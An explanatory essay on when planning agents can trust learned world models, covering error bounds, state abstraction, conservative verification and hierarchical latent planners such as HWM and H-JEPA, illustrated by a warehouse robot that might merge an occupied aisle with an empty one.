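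Suppose the robot's reference is a familiar route, and the model predicts that a shortcut would save 10 s. If the model could be wrong about the saving by up to 6 s and the estimate adds another 1 s of error, the robot takes the shortcut, because the predicted saving exceeds the total possible error of 7 s. If the predicted saving were only 5 s, the robot would keep to the familiar route, even with an equally accurate model. Zhu and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small error can reverse the order of two nearly equal actions, while a large error in something irrelevant may change no decision at all, so overall accuracy isn't enough to decide whether to trust a model.

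If the bounds hold, following the criterion never gives a lower expected return than the reference policy, even when the agent replans at every step. The data needed grows with the inverse square of the advantage, so confirming an advantage half as large takes four times as much.

In simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions, the criterion cut harmful uses of the model from 5.10% to 0.30% over 11,520 decisions. Zhu and colleagues then tested a version of the criterion on language-model agents that call software tools. Qwen-AgentWorld proposed changes to each call. The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed on three benchmarks.

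| Agent | Without the world model | Always accepting its proposal | Using the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 50.8 | 91.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0 | 50.7 | 92.0 |

Both agents performed worse when they always trusted the model, although many of its proposals were good. The improvement came from distinguishing the good proposals from the bad ones.

B is hard to find. Zhu and colleagues estimate it from past decisions whose outcomes they know, which works if new decisions resemble the old ones. If none of the past cases included a wet floor, B would be too small for one, and an ensemble fails for the same reason. In some systems, engineers can instead derive a bound that holds despite the model's errors.

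The criterion also applies only to expected return. If the return counts both time and collisions, a shortcut that is faster but slightly more likely to injure someone can meet the criterion. The designer still needs a separate limit on collision risk, and has to check the plan against that limit using a bound on the model's error in predicting collisions.

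## Which details can a model leave out without hiding a danger?

The warehouse robot's decisions don't depend on the colour of a carton, so a designer can leave colour out of its model. Such a model is an abstraction, meaning that it treats some different states as the same. Precise tests can show when merging states doesn't harm performance on a task, but a merger that passes them can still hide a danger.

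### When two states can count as one

The strictest of these tests is bisimulation, which comes from the study of programs that run in parallel. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, use a version for agents that collect rewards. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action,

- the agent gets the same reward in both, and
- the action has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states.

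An algorithm can find the groups by starting with all states in one group, then splitting any group whose states differ in their rewards or in which group an action leads to, until no group needs splitting. States that differ only in whether the carton in the robot's path is red or blue would stay together, because the robot has to stop for both. A planner that treats each group as a single state still finds the best plan.

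In practice the test is too strict, because the probabilities must match exactly. Suppose two charging bays differ only in how often the charger fails, 1.0% of the time in one and 1.1% in the other. They aren't bisimilar, although it hardly matters which one the robot uses. Ferns and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a distance between states:

d(s,s′) = max over a of [(1 − γ) × |r(s,a) − r(s′,a)| + γ × W]

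Here r is the reward, between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount, as before. W measures how much the action's next-state probabilities differ between the two states being compared. To turn one set of probabilities into the other, probability has to move between states. Each move counts as the amount moved times the distance between the two states, and W is the smallest possible total. For the charging bays, 0.001 of probability has to move from "charged" to "failed". No two states are more than 1 apart, so W is at most 0.001, and with γ = 0.9 the distance between the bays is at most 0.0009.

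A designer can now merge all states within a distance ε of a chosen one. Ferns and colleagues prove that the best achievable return computed for a merged state differs from the true figure for any of its members by at most

2ε/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, or 2%. With γ = 0.99, it is 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, or 20%, so an agent that gives more weight to the distant future can merge far less. In a small test on a grid of 25 cells, the actual errors were below the bound.

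This bound becomes useless as γ approaches 1, but a designer worried about delayed harm would want γ close to 1. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) gives bounds that also cover agents that maximise undiscounted total or average reward.

### Keeping only what affects the value of a plan

Bisimulation still asks a model to get right where every action leads. A planner may need less than that. Many planners estimate how good an action is by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of the state it leads to:

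update = expected reward + γ × expected v(s′)

where the function v gives a value to each state. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent if they produce the same updates for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions v. A planner that uses only those policies and functions can't tell the two models apart.

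A value-equivalent model can be wrong about what will happen. Suppose that after a certain turn the robot is equally likely to end up 10 s or 20 s from the packing station, depending on traffic. A model that always predicts a third spot, 15 s away, gives the right expected delivery time, even though the robot never ends up there.

Grimm and colleagues also calculate how much such a model may get wrong. In a world with 100 states and five actions, the transition probabilities are specified by 49,500 independent numbers. If a model has to agree with the world on ten independent functions v, for policies that together cover every action, up to 45,000 degrees of freedom remain. Each further independent function removes up to 500 more, and with 100 functions only the true model is left.

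This freedom helps a designer with a small network. Grimm and colleagues prove that the model that best fits the recorded transitions may not be value equivalent, even when another model of the same size is. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) similarly argues that conventional training may devote a model's capacity to irrelevant aspects of the environment, because it doesn't account for how the planner will use the model.

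The best-known example is MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. It learns to predict rewards, promising moves and the values of positions. It searches over future moves in a latent state that it never has to turn back into a picture of the board. Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence explains why this works. Leaving out details is harmless in a board game because the worst outcome is a loss, which the score records.

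### The aisle with a person in it

A warehouse robot's score may leave out the worst outcomes. Suppose aisles A and B are each 20 m long and take 10 s at full speed. Somebody is standing against the shelves in aisle B, leaving the robot just enough room to pass 0.3 m away without slowing down. If the designer trains the model only on delivery time, the two aisles have the same value, and the model may give them the same latent state.

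Exact bisimulation might still treat the aisles as different, because it compares every action, including steering into the person, and a collision would normally delay the delivery. But if the robot clips the person's heel and drives on without delay, the delivery times match and bisimulation no longer distinguishes the aisles.

Adding a guardrail later doesn't solve the problem, because it can only use information in the latent state. Suppose the chance of touching the person in aisle B is one in 1,000, the chance in aisle A is zero, and the designer allows at most one in 1,500. A model that averages over merged states, like the one in Ferns and colleagues' bound, predicts one in 2,000 for both aisles. Both aisles pass the guardrail, so the robot may take aisle B even though its risk exceeds the limit. If the model had merged ten aisles with one person among them, the predicted risk would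 be one in 10,000.

In their survey of world-model safety, Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe this as the difference between task sufficiency and safety sufficiency. A latent state is sufficient for the task if it holds what the agent needs to predict reward. Two situations can be the same in everything needed to predict reward and still differ in something the agent needs to know to choose a safe action. They list this as a risk of MuZero and similar models, and warn that a feature's irrelevance to reward is no evidence that it is irrelevant to safety.

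The survey has only indirect evidence that trained models lose hazards in this way. In the studies it cites, predictable but irrelevant background movement took up a visual model's capacity and made the agent worse at its task. Those studies measured lost reward rather than accidents, and they don't show which parts of a latent state represent a physical hazard.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also propose a way to check for the problem. An error is decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant comparison, such as which plans are allowed, which plan is safest, or how small the safety margin gets. Getting a carton's colour wrong changes none of these, but merging the aisles changes the safety ranking, because a full model ranks aisle A as safer and the merged model rates the two aisles equally. The check needs a more detailed model to compare with, so it suits testing before deployment better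 than use on the robot.

One remedy is to merge states only if they match in danger as well as reward. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) extends the bisimulation bounds for learned latent models to state labels and to the chance of reaching particular states. A designer could label the states in which somebody is within 0.5 m of the robot, which would help keep the model from merging the aisles. However, the paper guarantees only that merged states are close on average, so the error in a rare state can still be large. The guarantee also doesn't cover dangers that nobody has labeled.

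### Models that allow too much

Averaging hides the person because it mixes a dangerous state with a safe one. A designer can instead assume that a merged state is as dangerous as its most dangerous member. This is the idea behind a conservative abstraction, a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and perhaps others.

Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed the general theory in the 1970s for checking computer programs. Cousot (2008), in *Abstract Interpretation*, calls an abstraction sound if everything proved about the simplified program is true of the real one. Ordinary testing isn't sound, because it doesn't cover every run of the program. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, apply the same reasoning to programs and physical systems.

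The proof that it works is short. Say that a model state covers all the real states that the designer has merged into it, and suppose that three conditions hold:

1. For every state in which the real system can start, the model can start in a state that covers it.
2. Whenever the real system can move from s to s′, the model can move from any state covering s to some state covering s′.
3. A model state counts as unsafe if it covers even one unsafe real state.

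For any real run s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the first condition guarantees that the model can start in a state m₀ that covers s₀. The second guarantees that it can then move to a state m₁ that covers s₁, and so on up to a state m_T that covers s_T. If s_T were unsafe, m_T would be unsafe too by the third condition, and the model could reach it. So if the model can't reach an unsafe state, neither can the real system.

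The proof does not require the model to be accurate. The growing disc around a pedestrian is crude, but it meets all three conditions unless somebody runs, in which case the second condition fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

The extra behaviours in such a model may include lucky ones, like the person stepping out of the way at just the right moment. One safe run therefore doesn't prove that a plan is safe. The planner has to fix a plan and then check that every run the model allows under it is safe.

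The second condition also makes the check practical, because an engineer can test it one step at a time. Girard and Pappas note that this takes polynomial time for finite systems, far less than comparing all possible runs. In the special case called bisimulation, the matching works in both directions, so the model allows nothing the real system can't do. Girard and Pappas consider exact matching too strict for physical systems, and define approximate versions in which the model and the real system may differ by a bounded distance. Engineers can turn this distance into a safety margin.

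### The price is false alarms

A conservative model of the merged aisles has to allow for a person in either one, so the robot has to slow down in both. At 0.2 m/s, the robot can stop almost at once, but it takes 100 s to travel 20 m instead of 10 s. Slowing down is justified in aisle B but unnecessary in aisle A, where there is no danger.

False alarms can also come from the way a model describes a situation. Suppose two robots drive along a 50 m aisle, always 5 m apart. One of the simplest abstractions in Cousot's overview keeps only the range of each number. It records that the leading robot is between 5 m and 50 m and the other between 0 m and 45 m. Both ranges include 20 m, so the model allows a collision. A slightly richer abstraction also keeps limits on sums and differences of two numbers. It records that the positions differ by at least 5 m, which removes the false alarm.

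Cousot explains that no procedure can decide a non-trivial property for all programs, so every automatic tool must sometimes run forever, miss an error or raise a false alarm. But tools for particular families of programs, already in industrial use by 2008, produced very few false alarms or none.

### Adding detail only where an alarm is false

Engineers don't have to guess in advance which details will prevent false alarms. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, describe a procedure from 2000 that uses the alarms themselves to find out:

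1. Build a coarse conservative model and check it. If it can't reach an unsafe state, the real system is safe and the work is done.
2. Otherwise, take the run that leads to the unsafe state and replay it in the detailed system. If it works there too, the danger is real.
3. If the replay fails, find the first point at which the detailed system can't follow. Split the merged state just before that point so that the false run is no longer possible.
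4. Check the new model, and repeat.

Their example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The coarse model merges green and yellow into a single state, "go". Because green leads to yellow, "go" can lead to "go", so the model allows a run in which the light never turns red again. Replaying that run in the detailed system fails, because red always follows yellow. The procedure then separates green from yellow.

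In the warehouse, the first alarm would be a run in which the robot drives down an aisle and hits somebody. When the procedure replays that run through aisle A, no collision occurs because nobody is there, so it separates A from B in the model. The robot can now take A at full speed, and the model still leaves out every detail that never caused a false alarm.

Clarke and colleagues tried the procedure on a chip design from Fujitsu with about 10,000 lines of code and 350 variables. Two conventional checkers couldn't handle it. The new program simplified 144 of the variables and found a subtle error after three rounds of refinement. Finding the split that keeps the model smallest is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast way to do it, and the program uses a split that is good enough.

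Replaying an alarm is easier for a chip, because the design files describe it completely. In the warehouse, it needs a detailed model that includes how people move, and the result is only as trustworthy as that model. Cousot likewise points out that a proof about any finite model can be correct for the model and wrong for the system. Unlike a program that checks designs, though, the robot can clear some alarms by looking. If a laser scan shows that aisle A is empty and nobody else can get in, the robot doesn't need a simulation.

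### A model for each question

Refinement starts from one coarse model and adds to it, but Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Physically Viable World Models* that an agent should build a new model for every question. The question specifies an action, the outcome that matters and how accurate the answer has to be. The right model is the simplest one that keeps every distinction that could change the answer. A robot driving across a room may need to model only its own position and the free space, while a robot pouring a drink needs to model the shape of the glass, how full it is and how thick the liquid is.

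They argue against general-purpose predictors on the grounds that things that look alike can behave differently. They built simulated scenes that look nearly the same but differ in their hidden physics, and tested three kinds of model on them.

- GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, saw pictures of a ball on a ramp and had to say what would happen. Given little description, it sometimes decided that the ball would miss its target. Told that an aluminium ball would roll into a cup of water, it often answered that the cup might tip and spill. In the simulation, it did.
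- LTX-2, a video generator, continued the scene from its first frame. The ball's contact with the cup didn't produce the right motion of either, and the water moved inconsistently.
- The robot version of V-JEPA 2 planned how an arm should push a freestanding wall. Its plan roughly matched the intended motion when the arm pushed high up, but it didn't reliably adapt when the wall was made of concrete.

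These results describe what happened but don't include success rates, and stronger models have come out since. The language-model test is also weaker evidence against the model than it looks. Neither the picture nor the description gave the cup's weight or the friction under it, so "might tip" was a reasonable answer. Thorpe and colleagues themselves say that a model should give a conditional answer when the evidence doesn't settle the outcome. The concrete wall example supports their argument better, because a planner that compares predicted latent states with a picture of the goal has no explicit way to take the wall's weight into account.

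They also demonstrate one possible alternative, in which a simulated robot has to pour half the liquid out of a glass without knowing what the liquid is. The robot first makes a fixed test pour and records how quickly the other glass fills, how much liquid stays behind and how much spills. A search then runs simulations with different viscosities until one matches these measurements. The robot uses this estimate to work out how long to tilt the glass, which is longer for something like honey than for water.

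Another demonstration tests whether a truck can cross a flooded road. The program reconstructs the terrain from aerial pictures, adds simulated water and treats the truck as a rigid body. The truck fails the safety condition, but that verdict depends on assumed values for the depth of the water, the speed of the current and the firmness of the ground beneath, which the pictures don't show. Where such a quantity can't be measured, Thorpe and colleagues want the model to include either bounds on it or an explicit assumption about it. If the bounds include the true value and the model checks every value within them, the result is a conservative abstraction.

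The main objection is that some component has to choose the model. Thorpe and colleagues call it the orchestrator and say building one that works by itself is the central open problem. It would have to recognise that viscosity matters before any model containing viscosity exists. They suggest starting with a fixed library of models and reporting uncertainty when none clearly fits. Each new model also needs its own validation, whereas a single general model would need to be validated only once.

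A model built for one question can also hide a danger, because it omits whatever that question doesn't depend on. If the question is only which aisle is faster, the simplest sufficient model contains no people, so it again fails to distinguish an occupied aisle from an empty one. For every plan, a designer would have to add a second question about who could get hurt. The simplest models for the two questions may have little in common.

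### What people leave out

People seem to choose their own simplifications without much effort. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, a study that *Nature* published in 2022, propose that people weigh the usefulness of each detail against the effort of thinking about it. They write the value of a simplified picture c as

value(c) = U(plan made with c) − number of obstacles in c

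where U is how well the plan works in the real situation. Their experiments used mazes in which every step costs 1. On this formula, an obstacle is worth thinking about only if doing so saves more than one step.

In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes with seven obstacles and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were generally more aware of the obstacles that the formula includes. In a harder test, 78 people saw two obstacles after finishing a maze and had to say which one had been in it. They were more accurate and more confident about the obstacles that mattered for planning, even when those obstacles were far from the best route.

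Ho and colleagues then checked whether people had simply noticed some obstacles more than others. One control group looked at the same patterns for the same length of time without planning a route. Another followed a trail of crumbs along routes earlier participants had taken. After accounting for both groups' answers, the formula still helped explain what the planners remembered. When the researchers hid the obstacles until people moved the mouse over them, they were also more likely to uncover the ones the formula includes.

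This kind of simplification can go wrong in the same way as the robot's. Ho and colleagues give the example of somebody who plans to pull a coffee table across a living room without considering the couch, then trips over the couch. That simplification scores badly under the formula because the fall spoils the plan. But if U measures only the number of steps, including the person standing in aisle B doesn't save the planner any steps, so the best simplification leaves them out. The experiments didn't test danger, because obstacles in the maze could only block the way.

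They also don't explain how people find a good simplification. To calculate the formula's predictions, the researchers had a computer plan with each of the 128 possible subsets of a maze's seven obstacles. Thirty objects would have more than a billion subsets, so choosing the best simplification this way would take far more computation than planning with every object included.

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, offer a method that needs less computation. Their program starts simulating with very little in the scene, looks where the simulated motion is heading and adds the relevant objects it finds there. It makes useful predictions while representing only a small subset of the objects. Like the refinement loop, it adds detail as needed, but it doesn't start from a conservative model, so its simulation leaves out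 any object it hasn't yet looked at. A warehouse robot that looked only along its own path could miss somebody walking towards that path from the side. To be safe, it would have to search everywhere from which a person could reach its path before the robot could stop.

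## How does planning at several levels of detail work, and how well?

A model can leave out steps as well as details of a scene. To reach the packing station, a planner can first choose a few intermediate states, or subgoals, and then work out how to get from each one to the next, instead of predicting every quarter of a second of the trip. At the upper level it chooses among macro-actions, such as "drive to the end of this aisle", each of which stands for a sequence of basic actions.

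### What dividing the search saves

If the warehouse robot has its usual five actions and plans 12 steps (3 s) ahead, it has 5¹² possible plans, or about 244 million. A computer that checks a million plans per second would take about four minutes to check them all.

A planner can add an upper level with five macro-actions that each last four steps. Three macro-actions cover the same 3 s, and there are only 5³ = 125 ways to choose them. The upper level picks the best of these plans, which sets three subgoals. For each subgoal, the lower level tries all 5⁴ = 625 sequences of four basic actions, or 1,875 in total. The two levels together check 2,000 sequences, which takes 2 ms. A robot that replans before it reaches the first subgoal can skip the searches for the other two and check only 750 sequences.

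This works only if good subgoals exist and the lower level can reach them. There are 625 possible sequences of four basic actions, but the upper level considers only five outcomes, so the only safe route may not pass through any state it can propose. If the lower level can't reach a subgoal, the planner has to go back and try another upper-level plan. In this example, even searching below all 125 upper-level plans would mean checking only about 234,500 sequences, roughly a thousandth of the full search. But if all 125 plans failed, that still wouldn't show that the task was impossible, because a plan that avoids those subgoals might work.

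*A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* shows that a hierarchy can reduce an exponential search to a linear one, so a plan twice as long takes only about twice the work. It adds that the assumptions behind this result would be hard to guarantee in general.

### Abstract plans that can't be carried out

*Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* (Sacerdoti, 1974) presented ABSTRIPS, a program that solved a problem first in outline and then in increasing detail. It ranked the preconditions of each action by importance. At the top level, it considered only the most important ones. At each lower level, it restored some of the others and added steps to satisfy them.

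In *Abstraction in Nonlinear Planning*, Yang, Tenenberg and Woods apply this method to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With three discs, the top level ignores the smaller discs whenever it moves a larger one, so its plan has three moves, one per disc, in any order. The lower levels restore the rules for the medium disc and then the small one, and the planner adds moves to reach the full seven-move solution.

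They also prove that every problem with a detailed solution has an abstract plan that the planner can refine into a solution by adding steps, without undoing anything it has already achieved. However, the first abstract plan the planner finds may not be one it can refine this way. Someone who plans a flight from Toronto to Sydney before thinking about how to get to the airport may pick a flight they can't catch. Yang and colleagues therefore use a search that mainly refines the most developed plan but keeps working on some alternatives.

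Abstraction causes more trouble when the details affect one another. *An analysis of ABSTRIPS* finds that the program is built on the assumption that they don't, and that it can make planning slower when they do. In the warehouse, the upper level might choose the shortest aisle and leave the width of its gaps to the lower level. If a pallet leaves a gap of 0.5 m, the 0.6 m wide robot can't get through, however the lower level steers it.

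In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave macro-actions a standard form in reinforcement learning, called an option. An option is a policy with a condition for starting and a rule for stopping, for example "follow the aisle until it ends". If an agent can predict where it will be when an option ends, it can plan with options as it does with basic actions.

LeCun proposed in 2022 that agents should learn the levels themselves. His 2026 slides illustrate this with a diagram of a trip from his office in New York to Paris. The upper level's objective is to reduce the distance to Paris, so it plans to go to the airport. The distance to the airport then becomes the objective for the lower level, which plans to go down to the street and take a taxi. Higher levels predict further ahead but in less detail, and the diagram lists obstacles and traffic among the unknowns. It also puts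 guardrail costs at both levels.

### HWM: two models that share a latent space

Two systems from 2026, both with LeCun among their authors, put much of this proposal into practice. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), published in April, presents a method called HWM. It starts from an existing world model that predicts the next latent state from the current one and a basic action, and adds a second model that predicts further ahead:

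1. The team takes recordings of a robot at work and picks out a few moments as waypoints. For the real robot arm, it uses three from each clip of up to 4 s and chooses the middle one at random.
2. A network called the action encoder compresses all the basic actions between two waypoints into a short list of numbers. This list is the macro-action, and for the arm it has four numbers.
3. The upper model takes the latent state at one waypoint and the macro-action, and predicts the latent state at the next waypoint.
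4. Training adjusts the upper model and the action encoder together, to bring the prediction closer to the latent state computed from the actual camera image.

Nobody has to define the macro-actions or label the recordings with goals or rewards. To plan, the robot receives a picture of the goal, which the system encodes as a latent state z_g. The current picture becomes z₁. The upper level then looks for the macro-actions l₁, …, l_H that minimise

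‖z_g − F₂(l₁, …, l_H; z₁)‖

where F₂ is the latent state that the upper model predicts after the last macro-action, and the bars stand for the distance between two latent states. The prediction after the first macro-action becomes the subgoal, z̃. The lower level looks for the basic actions a₁, …, a_h that minimise

‖z̃ − F₁(a₁, …, a_h; z₁)‖

where F₁ is the lower model's prediction. The robot carries out the start of this sequence, takes a new picture, and plans again at both levels. Because the two models share a latent space, the lower level can compare its predictions with the subgoal directly.

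The table shows how often HWM and a planner with only the lower model completed their tasks. In Push-T, a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position. The number of steps is how far apart the start and the goal were in a recording.

| Task | One level | HWM |
|---|---|---|
| Real arm: pick up and place a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Real arm: pick up and place a box | 0% | 60% |
| Real arm: open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
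| Push-T, 25 steps | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T, 50 steps | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T, 75 steps | 17% | 61% |
| Unfamiliar mazes, longest routes | 44% | 83% |

On the real arm, the single-level planner is V-JEPA 2-AC. It failed completely with the cup because fetching the cup first makes the scene look less like the goal picture, and a planner that searches only a short way ahead selects actions that immediately make the scene look more like it. When people supplied a picture of the arm grasping the object as an intermediate goal, the same planner succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 80% with the box. The lower model could therefore predict well enough to do the task, but the search couldn't find a sequence of actions that reached the goal without the intermediate picture.

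HWM's 50 trials per object were five attempts at each of ten arrangements. Eight of the cup arrangements and six of the box arrangements gave the same result all five times, so the trials for each object are closer to ten independent tests than to fifty. π₀.₅-DROID, a model-free policy, succeeded in 68% of cup trials, almost as many as HWM, but only 36% of box trials. The comparison isn't exact, because π₀.₅-DROID received its goal in words and had an extra camera on the wrist. HWM used about 77 times less training data.

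The hierarchy also saved computation. On Push-T and in the mazes, HWM matched or beat the single-level planner with up to three times less planning compute. With the settings used for the real arm, the single-level search tries 2,400 sequences of six steps in each of 15 rounds, which takes 216,000 predictions. HWM's upper search tries 3,000 sequences of two steps in each of 15 rounds, and its lower search tries 800 sequences of two steps in each of five rounds, for a total of 98,000 predictions. A larger single-level model still succeeded less often than HWM. On the 75-step Push-T tasks, a single-level model with 98 million parameters succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 61% for HWM, which has 94 million.

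Part of the benefit comes from making fewer predictions in a row. To look 2 s ahead, the lower model has to chain up to 16 predictions, while the upper model makes one. In tests on held-out recordings, the lower model was more accurate up to about 1 s ahead and the upper model beyond about 1.5 s.

HWM's failures with the arm came mainly from misjudged depth and near misses, which the team takes as a sign that coarse subgoals can lose the detail that precise movements need. When people supplied the intermediate pictures, HWM's success rate rose from 70% to 80% for the cup and from 60% to 80% for the box. When too few numbers described the macro-action, the upper level couldn't find a valid plan, and with too many it often found one whose subgoals the lower level couldn't reach.

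### H-JEPA: a latent space for each level

In HWM, the upper level has to match every detail that the lower level represents. If the goal is a place in a maze, the position of each leg of a walking robot counts towards the distance from the goal, although it doesn't matter there. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, published in October, give each level a latent space of its own. In their simulated tests, training works like this:

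1. Level 1 encodes the camera image and learns to predict the latent state five time steps later.
2. Level 2 takes every second latent state from level 1 and encodes it again. It compresses the two level-1 actions in between into a macro-action of four numbers and learns to predict ten time steps ahead.
3. Level 3 does the same with level 2's states, 20 steps ahead, and level 4 looks 40 steps ahead.
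4. All levels train at once, and prediction errors at the upper levels also adjust the encoders below.

A network could make its predictions perfect by giving every image the same latent state. An extra term in the training objective prevents this by pushing the latent states to spread out like a normal distribution.

Planning again starts at the top, where the planner looks for macro-actions whose predicted final state is close to the goal in the top level's own latent space. The first predicted state becomes the subgoal for the level below. Since the two levels now describe the world differently, the lower level has to translate before it can compare. It minimises

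‖E₂(ẑ₁) − z̃₂‖²

where ẑ₁ is the state that level 1 predicts for its candidate actions, E₂ is level 2's encoder, and z̃₂ is level 2's subgoal. Level 1 therefore predicts in its own detailed space, but the planner judges those predictions in the coarser space above.

Zhang and colleagues compared hierarchies of different depths with LeWorldModel, the small single-level JEPA they used as level 1. In Visual AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot has to get through a maze. In FourRoom, a dot has to find its way between four rooms while a second dot moves around, and in Cube, an arm has to pick up and place a cube. The table shows the average percentage of 50 tasks completed.

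| Task | One level | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 18 | 39 | 73 | 63 |
| FourRoom | 41 | 81 | 96 | 80 |
| Cube | 32 | 47 | 60 | 55 |
| Push-T | 40 | 45 | 17 | 1 |

The three-level planner reached its 73% on AntMaze with less computation than the flat planner used. The flat planner has to chain up to 23 predictions to predict about 115 time steps ahead, while the top level of the three-level planner covers 100 steps with five predictions.

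The separate latent spaces helped too. When Zhang and colleagues made all levels share one space, as in HWM, the three-level planner completed only a little over half as many AntMaze tasks. In level 1's space, nearly every distant place in the maze looks equally far from the goal, so distance gives the planner no guidance about which way to go. In the upper levels' spaces, distance from the goal rises steadily along the corridors. In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) trained a single latent space so that distances reflect how long it takes to get from one state to another. They expected these distances to be less reliable for faraway goals and suggested a hierarchy of spaces as a remedy.

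In AntMaze, most of the rise to 73% came from breaking the route into subgoals rather than from a better measure of distance. When Zhang and colleagues planned with only level 1 of the three-level model but measured the distance to the goal at level 2 or 3, success was 21% or 22%. On FourRoom, however, changing the measure alone raised success from 43% to as much as 71%.

The hierarchy failed on Push-T once it had more than two levels, and Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause is a lack of long recordings. A three-level model needs training clips of at least 61 time steps and a four-level model needs at least 121, while Push-T recordings average 125 steps. The three-level model therefore had 58% as many training clips as the flat model, and the four-level model had 14%. The three-level model completed 17% of the tasks with the full hierarchy and 31% when the planner used only its lowest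 level, so the subgoals from the higher levels were making it worse.

In manipulation tasks, the upper levels also left out much less than LeCun's proposal would suggest. Upper levels drop details when some things in the scene change much faster than others, as the ant's legs do compared with its position. In the navigation data and in recordings of a simulated humanoid, the fastest part of the scene changed about 3 to 13 times as fast as the slowest. In the manipulation data, the ratio was only 1.2 to 1.6, and the upper levels kept nearly everything. The hierarchy still improved planning on Cube, but measuring distance at level 3 or 4 roughly halved the single-level planner's success rate there.

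The levels also seem to need different training data. In a separate AntMaze test with two levels, the lower model learned best from random exploration and the upper one from purposeful trips through the maze. That combination scored 67%, while swapping the two kinds of data scored 2%. If a company trained a warehouse robot's upper level on purposeful trips, most of the recordings would show drivers who avoided trouble, so the model might learn little about what happens when a route goes wrong.

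### When the upper level sets bad subgoals

*Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, July 2026) tests an approach that takes less compute, keeping LeWorldModel fixed and adding an upper level in the style of HWM, with macro-actions of 32 numbers. The table shows average success rates on Push-T by how far apart the start and goal were.

| Planner | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
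| One level | 94.0% | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| Two levels, unrestricted search | 89.3% | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Two levels, search near recorded macro-actions | 88.7% | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| The same, with all subgoals fixed at the start | 70.7% | 64.0% | 22.0% |

The plain two-level planner did worse than the flat one at every distance. To find out why, Caselli and colleagues replaced its subgoals on the 50-step tasks with states taken from successful recordings. Success rose to 73.3%, so the lower level could follow good subgoals but the upper level wasn't producing them.

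They then compared the macro-actions that the search chose with the recorded ones, over two upper-level steps. With the searched macro-actions, the predicted end state matched the real one almost perfectly, with an error of 0.011, compared with 0.216 for the recorded ones. But the first subgoal was over four times as far off, at 0.347 compared with 0.081. The search had found macro-actions that made the model predict success at the end without a usable path to it. This is model exploitation again, and here it affects the first subgoal, which is the one prediction that the lower level relies on.

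The remedy was to keep the search close to macro-actions that had occurred in the recordings, by starting from a stored sequence and trying only small changes to it. This improved the results at 50 and 75 steps, and at 75 steps the two-level planner beat the flat one. Committing to all the subgoals at the start helped further at 50 steps but hurt at 75, where the robot couldn't correct a poor sequence of subgoals later.

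HWM and H-JEPA also restrict the search by keeping each number in a macro-action within the range it usually had in training. This limit is weaker because it still allows combinations of numbers that never occurred together in training. Caselli and colleagues note that HWM did much better on Push-T with a larger lower model, so their results don't count against hierarchy in general.

The gains from the restricted search may be slightly overstated. At 50 and 75 steps, Caselli and colleagues tried eight settings for each two-level planner but only three for the flat one, and they report the best results for each. The two-level planner also didn't save computation here. At 50 steps, its two searches tried about 87,000 candidate sequences for a full plan, while the flat planner tried 9,000.

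### If the discarded object is a person

None of these studies measured collisions or any other harm. They judged the planners by completed tasks, except in offline tests of HWM and H-JEPA, which compared planned arm movements with an expert's without carrying out the plans. If the real arm had knocked something over but still put the cup in the right place, the trial would have counted as a success. The only damage they mention is a drawer wrecked by a robot running Octo, a policy tested for comparison. An appendix to *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* gives this as the reason the paper has no drawer results for two other policies. The safety of these planners therefore has to be judged from how they work.

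H-JEPA's FourRoom test shows most clearly what could go wrong. The second dot moves smoothly but jumps to a random place every 35 time steps on average. About one in seven of level 1's five-step predictions spans a jump, compared with roughly half of level 3's 20-step predictions. The upper levels can't predict where this dot will be, so training does little to make them represent it. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to read the positions of both dots from the latent states. The networks could recover the agent's position at every level, but their estimates of the second dot's position became less accurate at each higher level, and the dot fades from view in pictures reconstructed from the latent states.

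Dropping the second dot does no harm in FourRoom, because the dot can't collide with the agent or affect its task. But the upper levels drop it because it is hard to predict, and the same training would also drop a dangerous object that was hard to predict. In their theory of what such models discard, Zhang and colleagues list "other agents" alongside shadows as examples of distractors, which are things that move unpredictably whatever the robot does.

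People in a warehouse don't jump from room to room, so a model might keep track of them for longer than it does the dot in FourRoom. Somebody can also stay in aisle B for minutes, even if nobody can predict that person's next step. A higher level could learn to represent that somebody is working in the aisle and leave out the individual steps. FourRoom can't show whether it would, because the dot is always present and may reappear in any room.

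If the upper level leaves out whether a person is in the aisle, it treats occupied and empty aisles alike, as the merged model of aisles A and B did. A guardrail at that level can't distinguish them either.

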